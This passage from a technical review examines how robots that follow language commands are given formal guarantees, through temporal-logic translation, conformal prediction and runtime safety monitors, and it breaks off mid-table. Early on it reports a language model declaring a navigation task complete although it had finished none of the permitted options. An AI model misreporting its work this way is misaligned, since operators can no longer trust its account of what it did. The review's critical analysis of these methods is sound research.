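By the usual convention, "and" binds before "or", so the three rules apply only to the plant-and-TV option, and either of the other two options is enough alone. The language model's path includes a couch and then a chair, so it satisfies the formula. ViTL's path has to satisfy the plant option together with all three rules. It reaches the plant before the TV, the bed before the TV, and no couch before the TV. But it fails the formula because $\neg\text{toilet}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{couch}$ requires the robot to reach a couch at some point, and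 it never does.

Two changes restore the intended meaning. Brackets around the three options make the rules apply to all of them. Replacing "until" with a weak "until", written $\mathcal{W}$, also allows sequences in which the awaited event never happens, as long as the ban holds throughout. The next table shows the effect of each change, and its last column gives the smallest number of targets needed to satisfy each version.

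| Version of the formula | Bed, plant, TV | TV, bed, couch, chair | Fewest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | fails | satisfies | 2 |
| Brackets only | fails | fails | 4 |
| Weak "until" only | satisfies | satisfies | 2 |
| Both changes | satisfies | fails | 3 |

Only the version with both changes, the brackets and the weak "until", gives the verdicts in the paper and makes ViTL's three-target path the shortest valid one. In Liang and colleagues' second example, the language model visited five objects and declared the task complete although it had finished none of the permitted options, and its path fails even the printed formula. ViTL's path of TV, bed, toilet is again the shortest only with both changes, because going to the bed and then the toilet satisfies the formula as printed.

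The program behind the experiments may therefore use different conventions from the printed text, and the example doesn't show that the reported completion rates are wrong. Even so, a plan can be soundly proved to satisfy a formula and still violate the instruction. A planner that took the printed formula literally could send the robot to the toilet and then the bed, which would pass every check but break the rule against visiting a toilet before a couch.

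### Where the formula comes from

ViTL's translation step follows Lang2LTL, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, introduced. (They are a different group from the one behind *StopWatch*.) Earlier translators needed new training data for each environment. Lang2LTL avoids this by separating the names of places from the structure of the sentence. Given "go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank", it works in three stages:

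1. A language model picks out the two phrases that refer to places.
2. A program compares each phrase with the entries in a database of landmarks and chooses the closest match.
3. The system replaces the places with letters, which leaves "go to A, but only after B". A second language model translates this into $\Diamond A \land (\neg A\ \mathcal{U}\ B)$, and the program puts the landmarks back.

The first two stages were each right about 98% of the time, and the whole system produced the right formula for 81.83% of commands in 21 unfamiliar cities. Most errors came from the third stage, which did worse on formula types missing from its training data. On commands that crowd workers had written for an earlier project, accuracy was only 49.4%. The models are now old, but the drop suggests that test sets built from sentence templates may overstate how well a system handles commands written by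 people.

A physical Spot robot followed Lang2LTL's formulas in two indoor spaces with maps of labelled landmarks. The system handled 52 commands correctly, including 12 impossible ones that it refused. Another method, in which a language model wrote the robot's program directly, handled 23 of the 52 correctly and didn't recognise the impossible ones. The paper also mentions failures without counting them, so the 52 can't be read as a success rate. If two landmarks match a phrase equally well, such as two branches of the same café, Lang2LTL picks one at random, and the proof then applies to the one it picked.

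Language models that write formulas directly also make grammatical errors, such as leaving out a bracket. In LTLCodeGen, the model instead writes a short Python program that calls ready-made functions for "and", "until" and the other operators. Running the program prints the formula. If the code contains an error, the system returns the error message to the model for another attempt, so any formula the program prints is grammatical.

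Rabiei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 45 commands for a robot that already had a map. All 35 explicit commands worked, including those with bans and a fixed order. The other ten left the goal to be inferred, for example by mentioning Valentine's Day and a wish to watch a romantic comedy. GPT-4o wrote grammatical formulas with the wrong meaning for three of these, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so for all ten. Such a formula is more dangerous than an ungrammatical one, because the planner acts on it instead of rejecting it. LTLCodeGen's functions make the grouping unambiguous without brackets by putting each operator before the parts it joins, as in "& a b" for "a and b". But the list that the model receives has only one "until" and no weak version, so the other error in the printed ViTL example could still occur.

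*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a partial remedy, a program that converts the new formula and a set of standing safety rules into automata and checks whether every sequence that satisfies the formula also obeys the rules. If a sequence breaks a rule, the program returns it as a counterexample to guide a correction. A hospital could use this to catch any formula that lets the robot into an operating theatre. The check wouldn't catch a formula that sends the robot to the wrong ward by a permitted route. Conformal prediction can put a statistical limit on how often the translation is wrong.

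### Masking a plan while the model writes it

SELP, a 2025 system that Liang and colleagues compare with their own, uses the automaton earlier, while a language model is writing the plan. The model writes in small pieces of text, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) explains the general technique, constrained decoding, in which a program masks every next token that would violate a formal specification. If the formula bans the bedroom until the robot has been to the hall, and the plan so far doesn't include the hall, the program removes "bedroom" from the options, however high its probability.

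This is a stronger safeguard than asking the model to obey the rule, but SELP needs a map with the position of every landmark, and the robot carries out the finished plan without replanning. That might suit a warehouse whose staff keep the map up to date. In an unfamiliar flat, the plan would have to name places that nobody has found yet. If someone moves the umbrella after the mapping, the robot follows a valid plan to the umbrella's old position.

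The guarantee comes from enforcing the formula, not from giving it to a learned system as input. In Liu, Zheng and colleagues' *GraF-VTA* (2026), a network takes a signal temporal logic formula and camera images and generates the robot's path, but nothing in the network prevents it from generating a path that breaks the formula. On a simulated car-like robot that replanned as it moved, the network succeeded on 64% of tasks, even with a budget of 1,024 samples per task.

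### Planning before the labels are certain

A robot's map may give only a rough idea of where things are. Planning with temporal logic on such maps goes back at least to *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps* (2015). More recently, *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) divides the world into a grid and gives each cell a probability for every label, such as a 20% chance of being the pick-up point.

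Their planner combines the robot's position with the state of the automaton, so "in this cell with the pick-up done" and "in this cell with nothing done" are different situations. It calculates the best move in each situation, and when the robot's sensors reveal a label that differs from its earlier belief, it updates the map and calculates again. The costs are simple. Each move costs $\beta$, and costs further in the future count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A robot that searches forever therefore pays

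$$\beta + \gamma\beta + \gamma^2\beta + \dots = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Taheri and Aksaray set the penalty for breaking the formula so that the total also equals this amount. Any plan with some chance of completing the mission then has a lower average total than one with no chance, so the planner ranks it higher. The robot can read a neighbouring cell's label before moving there, so it can avoid a violation. Each new label leaves fewer unknown cells, so in a finite grid the robot must eventually finish.

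The proof assumes that the robot reads every label within sensor range correctly and that, at every moment, some plan could still succeed. Taheri and Aksaray tested the method on 500 random maps of 36 cells each, making sure that every map contained a pick-up point and a delivery point. The method completed all 500 missions, while an older method that planned once and never updated its beliefs completed 139. When they added updating to the older method, it also completed all 500, with slightly longer routes (10.67 moves on average against 9.75), so most of the improvement comes from replanning.

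Taheri and Aksaray call the assumption about labels unrestrictive because modern sensors are accurate. That is fair for their drone, which identified places by AprilTags, printed markers that a camera can read reliably, but much too optimistic for open-vocabulary search. The VLM that Shrote and colleagues tested missed a third of the visible targets, and looking again from the same spot rarely helped. With errors like that, the robot could misread a forbidden cell as safe and enter it, and the theorem would not apply.

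The second assumption fails whenever someone asks for an object that isn't there. Searching forever and violating the formula then score the same, so the planner's objective doesn't favor searching, which is the harmless option. A developer could raise the penalty for a violation, but if the robot faced even a small risk of one, the highest-scoring plan might then be never to finish, and the existing proof of completion would no longer hold.

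## Statistical guarantees from conformal prediction

A temporal-logic planner follows its formula exactly, but a language model usually wrote that formula and a detector supplied the labels on the map, and either can be wrong. Conformal prediction limits how often such errors reach the planner. It leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but replaces its single best answer with a set of answers, using the model's record on tasks with known answers to decide which ones to include.

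### How to set the threshold

Suppose a robot has to decide which of several objects is the umbrella in a request, and a model gives each candidate a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. The developer collects $n$ calibration tasks that played no part in training the model, and marks the right answer in each.
2. A program scores each right answer as 1 minus the model's confidence in it. A high score means that the model nearly overlooked the right answer.
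3. The program sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$. Here $a$ is the error rate the developer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new request, the robot scores every candidate in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold.

With 400 calibration tasks and an accepted error rate of 10%, $401 \times 0.9 = 360.9$, so the threshold is the 361st smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the robot keeps every candidate with a confidence of at least 0.17. Two umbrellas with confidences of 0.55 and 0.30 stay in the set, and a parasol at 0.04 drops out.

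The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new request comes from the same source as the 400 calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The right answer is in the set if the score falls in the first 361 places, which happens with probability 361/401, or 90.02%. This holds however good the model is, but a poor model gives right answers low confidence, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

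Low error rates need more data, because $k$ can't be larger than $n$. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{a} - 1,$$

so a 1% target needs at least 99 calibration tasks and a 0.1% target at least 999. With only 98 tasks, the robot could meet a 1% target only by keeping every possible answer. At the minimum, the threshold is the worst score in the whole calibration set, and one odd task can make every later set very long.

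The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can have a lower success rate. With 400 tasks and the 361st score as the threshold, about one calibration set in a hundred gives a true success rate below roughly 86%. To be 99% confident that a particular threshold achieves at least 90%, the developer would have to use the 374th score instead.

### Asking a person when several answers remain

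*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal prediction to language-based robot planning with KnowNo, a system tested mostly on robot arms. A language model proposed four possible next steps, and a program added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigned a probability to each option, and a conformal threshold removed the unlikely ones. If one option remained, the robot carried it out, and if several remained, it asked a person to choose. For example, "place the bowl in the microwave" could leave two options when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl were on the counter.

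If the person always chooses correctly, the robot gets a wrong plan only when the right option is missing from the set, so the limit on how often that happens is also a limit on wrong plans. Ren and colleagues calibrated the system on 400 examples, with a correction for unlucky calibration sets like the one above. In a kitchen test with a mobile robot and a target of 85%, the plan was right in 87% of trials, and the robot asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same model planned correctly in 62%. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, in a test without the robot, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but requests for help rose to 86%. These models are long out of date, so a current model would probably ask much less often.

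The planner chose correctly in 87% of the kitchen tasks, but the robot completed only 76%. The 11-point gap came from failures in recognition or movement, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The limit also applies to errors across all trials, so the error rate could be higher in those where the robot acts alone. The robot acted without help in 33% of the kitchen trials. An 85% target allows errors in 15% of all trials, and if all of those errors occurred when the robot acted alone, it would be wrong in 45% of its unaided trials. The real share was probably much lower, but the theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem also assumes that people choose correctly. If they chose the wrong option in 5% of the trials that needed help, the failure rate would rise by about 3.4 percentage points.

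*Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should stop exploring. The robot searched a building to answer a multiple-choice question, such as where someone had left a black suitcase. After each picture, a VLM gave a confidence $f$ in each answer and a relevance $R$ for the picture, and the program computed $R(f-1)$ for each answer. The program permanently eliminated any answer whose value fell below the threshold, and the robot stopped when only one answer was left.

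Multiplying by relevance stops the robot from ruling out answers based on a picture of a blank wall. Suppose the threshold is −0.5 and the VLM gives "bedroom" a confidence of 0.2. In a picture with relevance 0.1, the value is −0.08, which is above the threshold, so the robot keeps "bedroom" as a possible answer. If the relevance is 0.9, the value falls to −0.72 and the robot rules "bedroom" out.

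With 300 questions for calibration and 200 for testing, this rule worked clearly better than stopping when the VLM's probabilities looked decisive. But even when the robot used all its permitted steps, it answered only about 60% of questions correctly, largely because the VLM misread images that showed the answer. The guarantee covers only whether the right answer stays among the candidates. If several candidates are left when the robot runs out of steps, it guesses, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often that guess is wrong.

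### Translating a command one piece at a time

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, apply conformal prediction to the translation of commands into LTL. The system builds the formula from left to right, and each step is a question about which operator, bracket or basic statement comes next. "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" should become

$$\Diamond\big(\text{red box picked up} \land \Diamond(\text{in storage} \land \text{put down})\big).$$

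At each step, GPT-4o answers the same question ten times. A program discards malformed answers, merges near-synonyms such as "red box" and "red package", and uses each answer's share of the total as its confidence. Answers above the threshold form the set. If the set has one answer, the program adds it to the formula. Otherwise a second model, DeepSeek-V3, repeats the procedure, and the program keeps only answers in both models' sets. If several remain, the user chooses. If none of them is right, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

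A 95% guarantee on each step would not be enough. If a formula had 12 pieces and each step independently kept the right one 95% of the time, all 12 would be right in only 54% of formulas. The rank argument also does not apply to the individual steps, because each question includes the answers to the earlier ones.

Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore treat each calibration command as a single unit and score it by its worst moment:

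$$r_i = 1 - \min_{k,\,m} F_m(s_{i,k}),$$

where $s_{i,k}$ is the right piece at step $k$ of command $i$, and $F_m$ is the share of model $m$'s answers that gave it. If both models gave the right piece at least 80% of the time, except for one bracket that DeepSeek-V3 gave only 30% of the time, the command's score is 0.7. The threshold comes from these whole-command scores. With 200 calibration commands and a 95% target, it is the 191st smallest. If a new command's worst moment is within the threshold, all its other moments are too, so the right piece survives at every step.

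The finished formula is then guaranteed to match the meaning of the command in at least 95% of cases, or whatever target the developer sets. The guarantee holds for new commands from the same source as the calibration commands, as long as the user picks the right piece whenever the program offers it.

The tests used a collection of 1,000 delivery and transport commands. Each run drew 200 for calibration and 20 for testing, with ten runs per target. The table gives percentages.

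| Target | Right formulas, two models | Commands that needed the user | Right formulas, GPT-4o only | Commands that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.4 | 0 | 95.3 | 30 |
| 97 | 96.8 | 2.5 | 97.0 | 36 |
| 99 | 99.2 | 4 | 98.2 | 36.5 |

The results are close to the targets, but 200 test commands are too few to confirm the match precisely. A result of 95% on 200 commands has a Wilson interval of 91% to 97%. Averages over ten runs of 20 commands should be multiples of half a percentage point, but most of the accuracy figures are not, so it is unclear how many commands they cover.

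The second model greatly reduced the need for a person. When the system took GPT-4o's most common answer at every step, it translated 87.4% of a separate sample of 182 commands correctly. With both models and a 95% target, it reached 94.4% without consulting the user. Comparing the two sets removes wrong answers only where the models make different mistakes. The program also skips DeepSeek-V3 when GPT-4o's set has a single member, so neither DeepSeek-V3 nor the user checks an error that GPT-4o makes consistently. Such errors count towards the 5% that the target permits.

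Sampling more answers also reduces how often the robot asks the user for help. With GPT-4o alone and a 95% target, cutting the number of samples from ten to five left accuracy at about 95% but raised the share of commands that needed the user's help from 30% to 58%.

Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets, as in ViTL's printed formula. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote

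$$\Diamond(\text{monument} \land \text{photo}) \land \Box\,\text{monument}.$$

This requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. The "always" belongs inside the first pair of brackets, so it applies only once the robot has arrived.

The guarantee also depends on whose interpretation of a command counts as correct. One command told the robot to avoid region 5 until it reached street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. The researchers' formula lets the delivery start at any time, but the command could also reasonably mean that the delivery starts only at street 4. A user who meant the second would get the wrong behaviour from a formula that counts as correct. If the people who label the calibration commands interpret such phrases differently from the people who later use the robot, the 95% guarantee no longer holds for those users.

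### Withholding a doubtful formula

ConformalNL2LTL has to control the translation from the first symbol. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, instead take the finished formula from any translator and either pass it to the planner or withhold it. (They are a different group from the one behind *VerNav*.) Two checks produce a score:

- In back-translation, GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English without seeing the original command. GPT-5.4 then rates how well the two sentences agree on logic, timing and overall meaning.
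- In repeated translation, the translator handles the command five times, and a program measures how many of the formulas are logically equivalent.

The system averages the two results and accepts the formula if the combined score, where higher means more doubtful, is at or below a threshold. If a threshold would accept $E$ wrong formulas out of $n$ in the calibration set, it is allowed when

$$\frac{E+1}{n+1} \le a,$$

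and the program uses the highest threshold that qualifies. With 200 calibration commands and a 10% limit, it can accept up to 19 wrong formulas.

Repeated translation and back-translation catch different errors. In tests with signal temporal logic (STL), 37.5% of the formulas that the translator produced consistently were still wrong, so agreement alone is weak evidence. Repeated translation also gives many commands the same score, and at a 10% limit the system had to withhold every formula when it used only that check. It accepted 28.0% of formulas with back-translation alone and 34.7% with both checks.

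The next table shows how much usable output is left at a 10% limit. SpaTiaL is a temporal logic with spatial relations such as "inside" and "touching". The error ranges cover three levels of difficulty, and the last column is calculated from the limit and the acceptance rate.

| Formal language | Translator | Wrong without selection | Accepted | Accepted formulas that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
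| SpaTiaL | Fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B | 4% to 31% | 88.9% | up to 11% |
| STL | GPT-5.2 with examples | 42% to 55% | 34.7% | up to 29% |
| LTL | GPT-5.2 with examples | 50% to 65% | 0% | – |

The last column is higher than 10% because the "10% risk" limit applies to the share of all commands whose formula is both wrong and accepted, not the share of accepted formulas that are wrong. A withheld formula counts as harmless. If the system accepts 34.7% of formulas and the wrong ones among them make up 10% of all commands, then 29% of the formulas that reach the planner are wrong.

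For LTL, the system withheld every formula because even the lowest-scoring ones included too many errors. Wang and colleagues also set separate thresholds for each level of difficulty. Commands with at most two basic statements were the hardest and still produced no accepted formulas, since their data couldn't support any limit below 18.4%. For commands with four or more statements, wrong accepted formulas made up 9.8% of all commands. The translator was right on only 49.7% of these commands, so even with a perfect score, about one in six accepted formulas would be wrong.

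The same model, GPT-5.2, translated 95.3% of ViTL's generated commands correctly. The commands in the two sets are worded differently and follow different conventions, and 114 instructions in the benchmark used here have conflicting reference formulas. A model's accuracy on one set of commands is evidently a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, and a threshold calibrated on ViTL's commands would be useless here.

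When a formula is withheld, the robot could show the user the back-translation and ask whether that is what they meant. The researchers didn't test this, and people may approve a sentence that sounds right without noticing a misplaced time limit.

### Uncertain labels on the map

Even with a correct formula, a robot still needs correct labels. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that when perception errors are random, a guarantee about the mission must also be probabilistic. Many planners therefore track a probability for each possible state of the world, but this requires a model of the sensors' errors. Few developers have a trustworthy error model for a VLM asked about arbitrary objects.

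*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) replaces the sensor model with calibration data. The paper describes its method as the first to apply conformal prediction to the uncertainty of a semantic map, which records what things are as well as where they are. The user sets a mission completion rate, and the planner is designed to reach it in an unknown environment with any existing mapping program. The closest earlier work applied conformal prediction to object detectors, but only for geometric planning, which considers where obstacles are and not what they are.

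As in translation, setting the target for the whole mission matters because small error rates add up. Suppose every object on a map has a set of possible labels that omits the true one 5% of the time. With 20 objects and independent errors, the chance that at least one set is wrong is 64%. For a mission that depends on only three of those objects, the chance that at least one of their sets is wrong is still 14%.

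A planner could use label sets cautiously. If an object's set is "bed or sofa" and the formula forbids going near a bed, the planner would treat the object as a bed. If the formula requires a visit to a bed, the object wouldn't count until the robot had looked from closer up or asked. Objects that look alike would often share a set. Even CLOSER often accepted sofas as beds, so a robot with a strict error limit would probably spend a lot of time inspecting them.

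If a robot is asked to find an umbrella and there is none in the building, no set of detected objects can contain the right answer. The guarantee applies to requests for missing objects only if the calibration tasks include such requests and allow "not here" as an answer.

### Requests unlike the calibration tasks

All of these guarantees assume that the requests a robot receives in use resemble the calibration tasks. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They kept the thresholds from the delivery commands and gave the system 200 commands about communication, conversation with people and exploration, such as sending sensor data after another robot confirms. The table gives percentages.

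| Target | Right formulas, familiar tasks | Right formulas, new tasks | New-task commands that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94.4 | 79.5 | 3.5 |
| 97 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 4 |
| 99 | 99.2 | 84.5 | 6 |

With a 95% target, failures were four times the limit, and with a 99% target, more than 15 times. The system still asked the user about only a few commands, hardly more than before. In most of the failures, the right piece was missing from one or both models' sets. A robot with this system could therefore start making many more mistakes without asking many more questions, so its owner wouldn't notice the problem from the rate of requests.

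SCP-NL2TL includes a filter for this problem. Before translation, it compares the command with a stored collection of familiar ones and rejects it if it lies unusually far from its nearest neighbours. The filter also uses conformal prediction, so it should reject at most 5% of familiar commands. Wang and colleagues tested it with mild shifts, by calibrating on STL commands of one difficulty and testing on another. Without the filter, four of the six shifts pushed the share of wrong accepted formulas above the 10% limit, to as much as 15.1%. The filter brought three of these back under the limit. It made no difference in the worst case, where the new commands were simpler than the calibration commands but looked similar to them. With the easiest commands, it cut wrong accepted formulas from 10.9% of commands to 2.6%. In four of the six shifts, commands that the threshold would have accepted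 but the filter rejected made up 5.2% to 15.6% of all commands. Between 39% and 72% of these had wrong translations, so the filter also blocked some correct ones.

These figures need some caution because two of the three unshifted settings in the same table are also over 10%. The paper's text also gives 10.9% or more for all six shifts, but the table lists two below that.

Shifts of this kind affect perception as well, as when the fixed confidence threshold in the CLOSER tests stopped working in unfamiliar scenes. Open vocabulary makes them hard to avoid, since people can ask for anything. Suppose 90% of requests resemble the calibration tasks, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% are of a new kind on which the method could fail every time. The overall failure rate could then reach

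$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 14.5\%.$$

Even a small share of unfamiliar requests can cause more errors than the guarantee allows. Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest using robust conformal prediction in future work. It would keep the guarantee for any source of requests within a chosen distance of the calibration data, but the developer would have to know how much real requests will differ from that data.

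A guarantee can also hold on average but fail badly for a particular kind of object. If the robot's set omits the right answer in 2% of everyday requests and 32% of unusual ones, and one request in ten is unusual, it omits the right answer in 5% of requests overall. A person who often asks for unusual things will find the robot much less reliable than the stated limit suggests. Separate thresholds for each group would fix this, but each group needs its own calibration data. A 1% limit for each of the 379 categories in the HM3D-OVON benchmark would require at least 37,521 calibration tasks and would not cover categories outside the list.

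Requests from the same building also aren't interchangeable with a request from a new one, because they share the building's lighting and furniture. The 2,000 validation episodes of HM3D ObjectNav come from only 20 buildings. If a developer took one random episode from each to make the rank argument valid for a new building, the lowest error rate they could guarantee would be 1/21, or about 4.8%.

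### Adding up the limits

A robot that translates a command and then grounds its words in the scene can fail at either stage. The union bound limits the total:

$$P(\text{translation or grounding fails}) \le P(\text{translation fails}) + P(\text{grounding fails}).$$

If translation errors affect at most 5% of requests and grounding errors at most 10%, the two together cause at most 15% of requests to fail, whether or not the errors are independent. At exactly those rates, the total would be 14.5% if the errors were independent and 10% if every translation error fell on a request that grounding also got wrong.

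The sum of the two limits is still a share of all requests, so when the system withholds formulas, the error rate among the commands the robot carries out can be higher. Suppose a system accepts 35% of commands, with a 10% limit on wrong accepted formulas and another 10% limit on grounding errors. At most 20% of all commands then lead to one of these errors, but that could be 57% of the commands the robot carries out.

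Splitting an allowance among more modules means each one needs more calibration tasks. To limit the total for five modules to 1%, a developer could give each one 0.2%, which would take at least 499 tasks per module. Calibrating several stages together, as ConformalNL2LTL does with the steps of a formula, uses a single allowance and needs only 99 tasks for a 1% limit. But the developer would have to repeat the calibration whenever any stage changes, including when a vendor updates the language model.

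## Limits on motion enforced while the robot runs

Even with well-calibrated thresholds, a robot will sometimes set off towards the wrong umbrella. A separate program can keep it from hitting a wall or driving off a ledge on the way. That program needs no information about the target, because it only checks where the robot's body is about to go.

### Driving only through measured space

*WildOS* (Shah, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Dynamics Spot that searches outdoors for objects such as a golf cart or an orange flag. A laser scanner measures the ground within about 10 m, and a program marks each patch as passable or not. A second program places points at least 0.5 m from any obstacle or unmeasured ground, and links two points only if the robot could travel between them without a collision. The robot plans its route along these links.

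A vision model affects only the choice between routes. It gives each frontier $v$ a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how promising the view beyond it looks, and the planner picks the frontier with the lowest cost:

$$d(\text{robot}, v) + z(s)\,d(v, \text{goal}), \qquad z(s) = 1 - 20\log s.$$

This formula omits a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Suppose two frontiers are each 5 m away and 40 m from the goal, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, their costs are about 129 and 600, so the robot goes to the first. If the model gave the 0.9 to a dead end, the robot wastes the trip. But no score can add a link through a fence, so Shah and colleagues argue that recognition errors waste time but don't compromise safety.

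The argument follows from the design, and the WildOS trials don't test it directly. In the runs that compared WildOS with other methods, the robot drove to a fixed point with object recognition switched off, and nobody deliberately gave it wrong scores. Over six of those runs, about 1.4 km in total, no operator had to intervene. By the $3/n$ rule, that is compatible with interventions as often as every 460 m.

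### What a geometric map misses

The limit can fail when the robot's measurements are wrong. Laser light can pass through a glass door, making it look like open space, and still water can look like flat ground. WildOS's vision model learned to treat water as unsafe, but the robot uses the model's output only beyond the 10 m map. Within the map, it relies on the laser alone, which Shah and colleagues say may not be enough for water hazards.

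The map also stores a single height for each patch of ground, so it represents overhangs and tunnels badly. A table could appear as a solid block or as open floor, depending on which surface the program records.

A planner that treats the robot as a point can choose movements that its body doesn't have room to make. A robot 70 cm long and 30 cm wide fits through a 50 cm gap if it goes straight, but needs 76 cm to turn on the spot. This kind of planning error caused the four-legged robot to wedge its rear in a doorway. A planner can prevent it by checking the body's whole outline throughout each turn.

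Moving people are harder to avoid, since space that was free a moment ago may not be free now. WildOS's formulation assumes a static environment. A robot driving at 1 m/s that needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.55 m in the 0.8 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.12 m in that time. To stop half a metre short of the person, the robot must start reacting when they are still about 2.2 m apart, and it can't do that if the person steps out from behind a door closer than that distance.

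### A rule with a margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express a rule such as "stay at least 0.5 m from people" and also measure how nearly the robot broke it. If $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest person at time $t$, the rule and its margin are

$$\Box\,(d(t) \ge 0.5), \qquad \text{margin} = \min_t\,\big(d(t) - 0.5\big).$$

Suppose the robot takes these readings as it passes someone in a corridor:

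| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Distance minus 0.5 m | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The margin for an "always" rule is the smallest value over time, here −0.1 m, so the robot broke the rule by 10 cm. An "eventually" rule uses the largest value instead, so "leave the pavement within 5 seconds" has a positive margin if the robot gets clear at any point in that time.

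A monitor can calculate the margin while the robot moves and act before it reaches zero. At two seconds, the margin is 0.1 m and shrinking, which is a good reason to brake. The margin also shows how much sensor error the rule can absorb. If the distance readings can be off by 15 cm, the robot may already have broken the rule at two seconds. With one reading per second, the person could also have come closer between readings without the monitor detecting it.

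### Rules as costs on a map

*From Language to Logic*, by Sakano, Harrington and Xu (2026), proposes a single architecture that combines such rules with a VLM. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments in simulation or on a robot, and the software is still in development.

An operator writes rules in English, and a person translates them into STL. The paper assumes that this translation is correct. The VLM then labels the camera image, giving every pixel a probability for each kind of surface or object in the rules. If $S_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $c_k$ the cost the operator assigned to it, the pixel's cost is

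$$C = \sum_k S_k\,c_k.$$

A planner searches the resulting map for a path with a low total penalty, and a program checks that path against the STL rules before the robot moves. If part of the path has a negative margin, the planner repairs that part, then a longer stretch if necessary, and the whole route if that also fails. During the drive, a monitor keeps computing the margins and triggers a new plan when the robot breaks a rule. As described, the monitor acts only after a violation, though a developer could set it to act while the margin is still slightly positive.

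Writing a ban as a cost also weakens it. If grass costs 1 per pixel, water costs 100, and the VLM is 90% sure that a pond is grass, each pixel of the pond has an expected cost of $0.9 + 10 = 10.9$. Crossing ten of them costs 109, which is less than a detour over 150 pixels of grass. An infinite cost for water wouldn't solve this, because any pixel with even a 1% chance of being water would become impassable. The later STL check doesn't help much either, since it relies on the same labels.

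The hand translation is another weak point. One rule tells the robot to stop at a stop sign for at least three seconds, and Sakano and colleagues write it as

$$\Box\,\big(\text{at stop sign} \rightarrow \Box_{[0,3]}\ \text{speed} = 0\big).$$

The formula requires a three-second wait starting from every moment the robot is at the stop sign. After three seconds the robot is still there, so it must wait another three, and it can never leave. The formula works only if "at stop sign" is true just at the moment of arrival. A simulation would probably have exposed this problem quickly.

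### Blocking an action before it starts

Experiments on runtime enforcement go back at least to 2023, when *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues) put a monitor between a language model and the robot. GPT-4 proposed one action at a time, such as "walk to bathroom". The monitor used an automaton to track an LTL formula and blocked any action that would violate it. It then gave GPT-4 an explanation, for example that the robot had to enter the living room first, and GPT-4 tried again.

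The table gives percentages from simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered handling objects.

| Method | Room rules: tasks completed | Room rules: runs without a violation | Object rules: tasks completed | Object rules: runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90 | 38 | 94 | 30 |
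| Rules in the prompt | 100 | 56 | 100 | 56 |
| Monitor, unchecked formulas | 76 | 84 | 88 | 94 |
| Monitor, formulas checked by experts | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

With correct formulas, the monitor prevented every violation and barely reduced the number of completed tasks. Mistranslated formulas reduced it much more, because a wrong rule can block harmless actions as well as allow harmful ones. On a physical Spot with up to ten rules, the monitor again prevented all violations, and the robot completed 98% of its tasks. With the rules in the prompt instead, the robot also completed 98%, but only 34% of runs were free of violations.

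GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably follow written rules more often. The 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because the monitor got the exact position of everything from the simulator. On the Spot robot, the system had direct access to object states. Yang and colleagues leave open-vocabulary recognition to future work, so the experiment shows only that the enforcement works when the labels are right.

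### Slowing down at the edge of a hazard

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a more recent system that has to find hazards itself, without being given a map or a list of rules. A VLM takes the camera image and outputs statements such as "around the wet-floor sign is unsafe" or "between the cones is unsafe". A segmentation model outlines the objects, and depth readings place the outlines on a grid of 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points recorded there were safe.

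A control barrier function then limits the robot's speed near the edge of the safe area. If $h$ is the distance to the edge in metres, every command must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -0.25\,h.$$

The robot may approach the edge at up to 0.5 m/s from two metres away and up to 0.1 m/s from 40 cm, and it may not move any further towards the edge once it reaches it. The filter changes the planned command only as much as this limit requires, so it doesn't interfere when the robot moves along the edge or away from it.

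Ravichandran and colleagues tested the filter on two kinds of task. In one, the planner deliberately steered the robot toward a hazard, and the filter had to keep the robot out of it. In the other, the route was harmless and the filter had to let the robot pass. The table converts the reported percentages into counts.

| Filter | Simulation: hazards avoided | Simulation: harmless routes completed | Spot: hazards avoided | Spot: harmless routes completed |
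|---|---|---|---|---|
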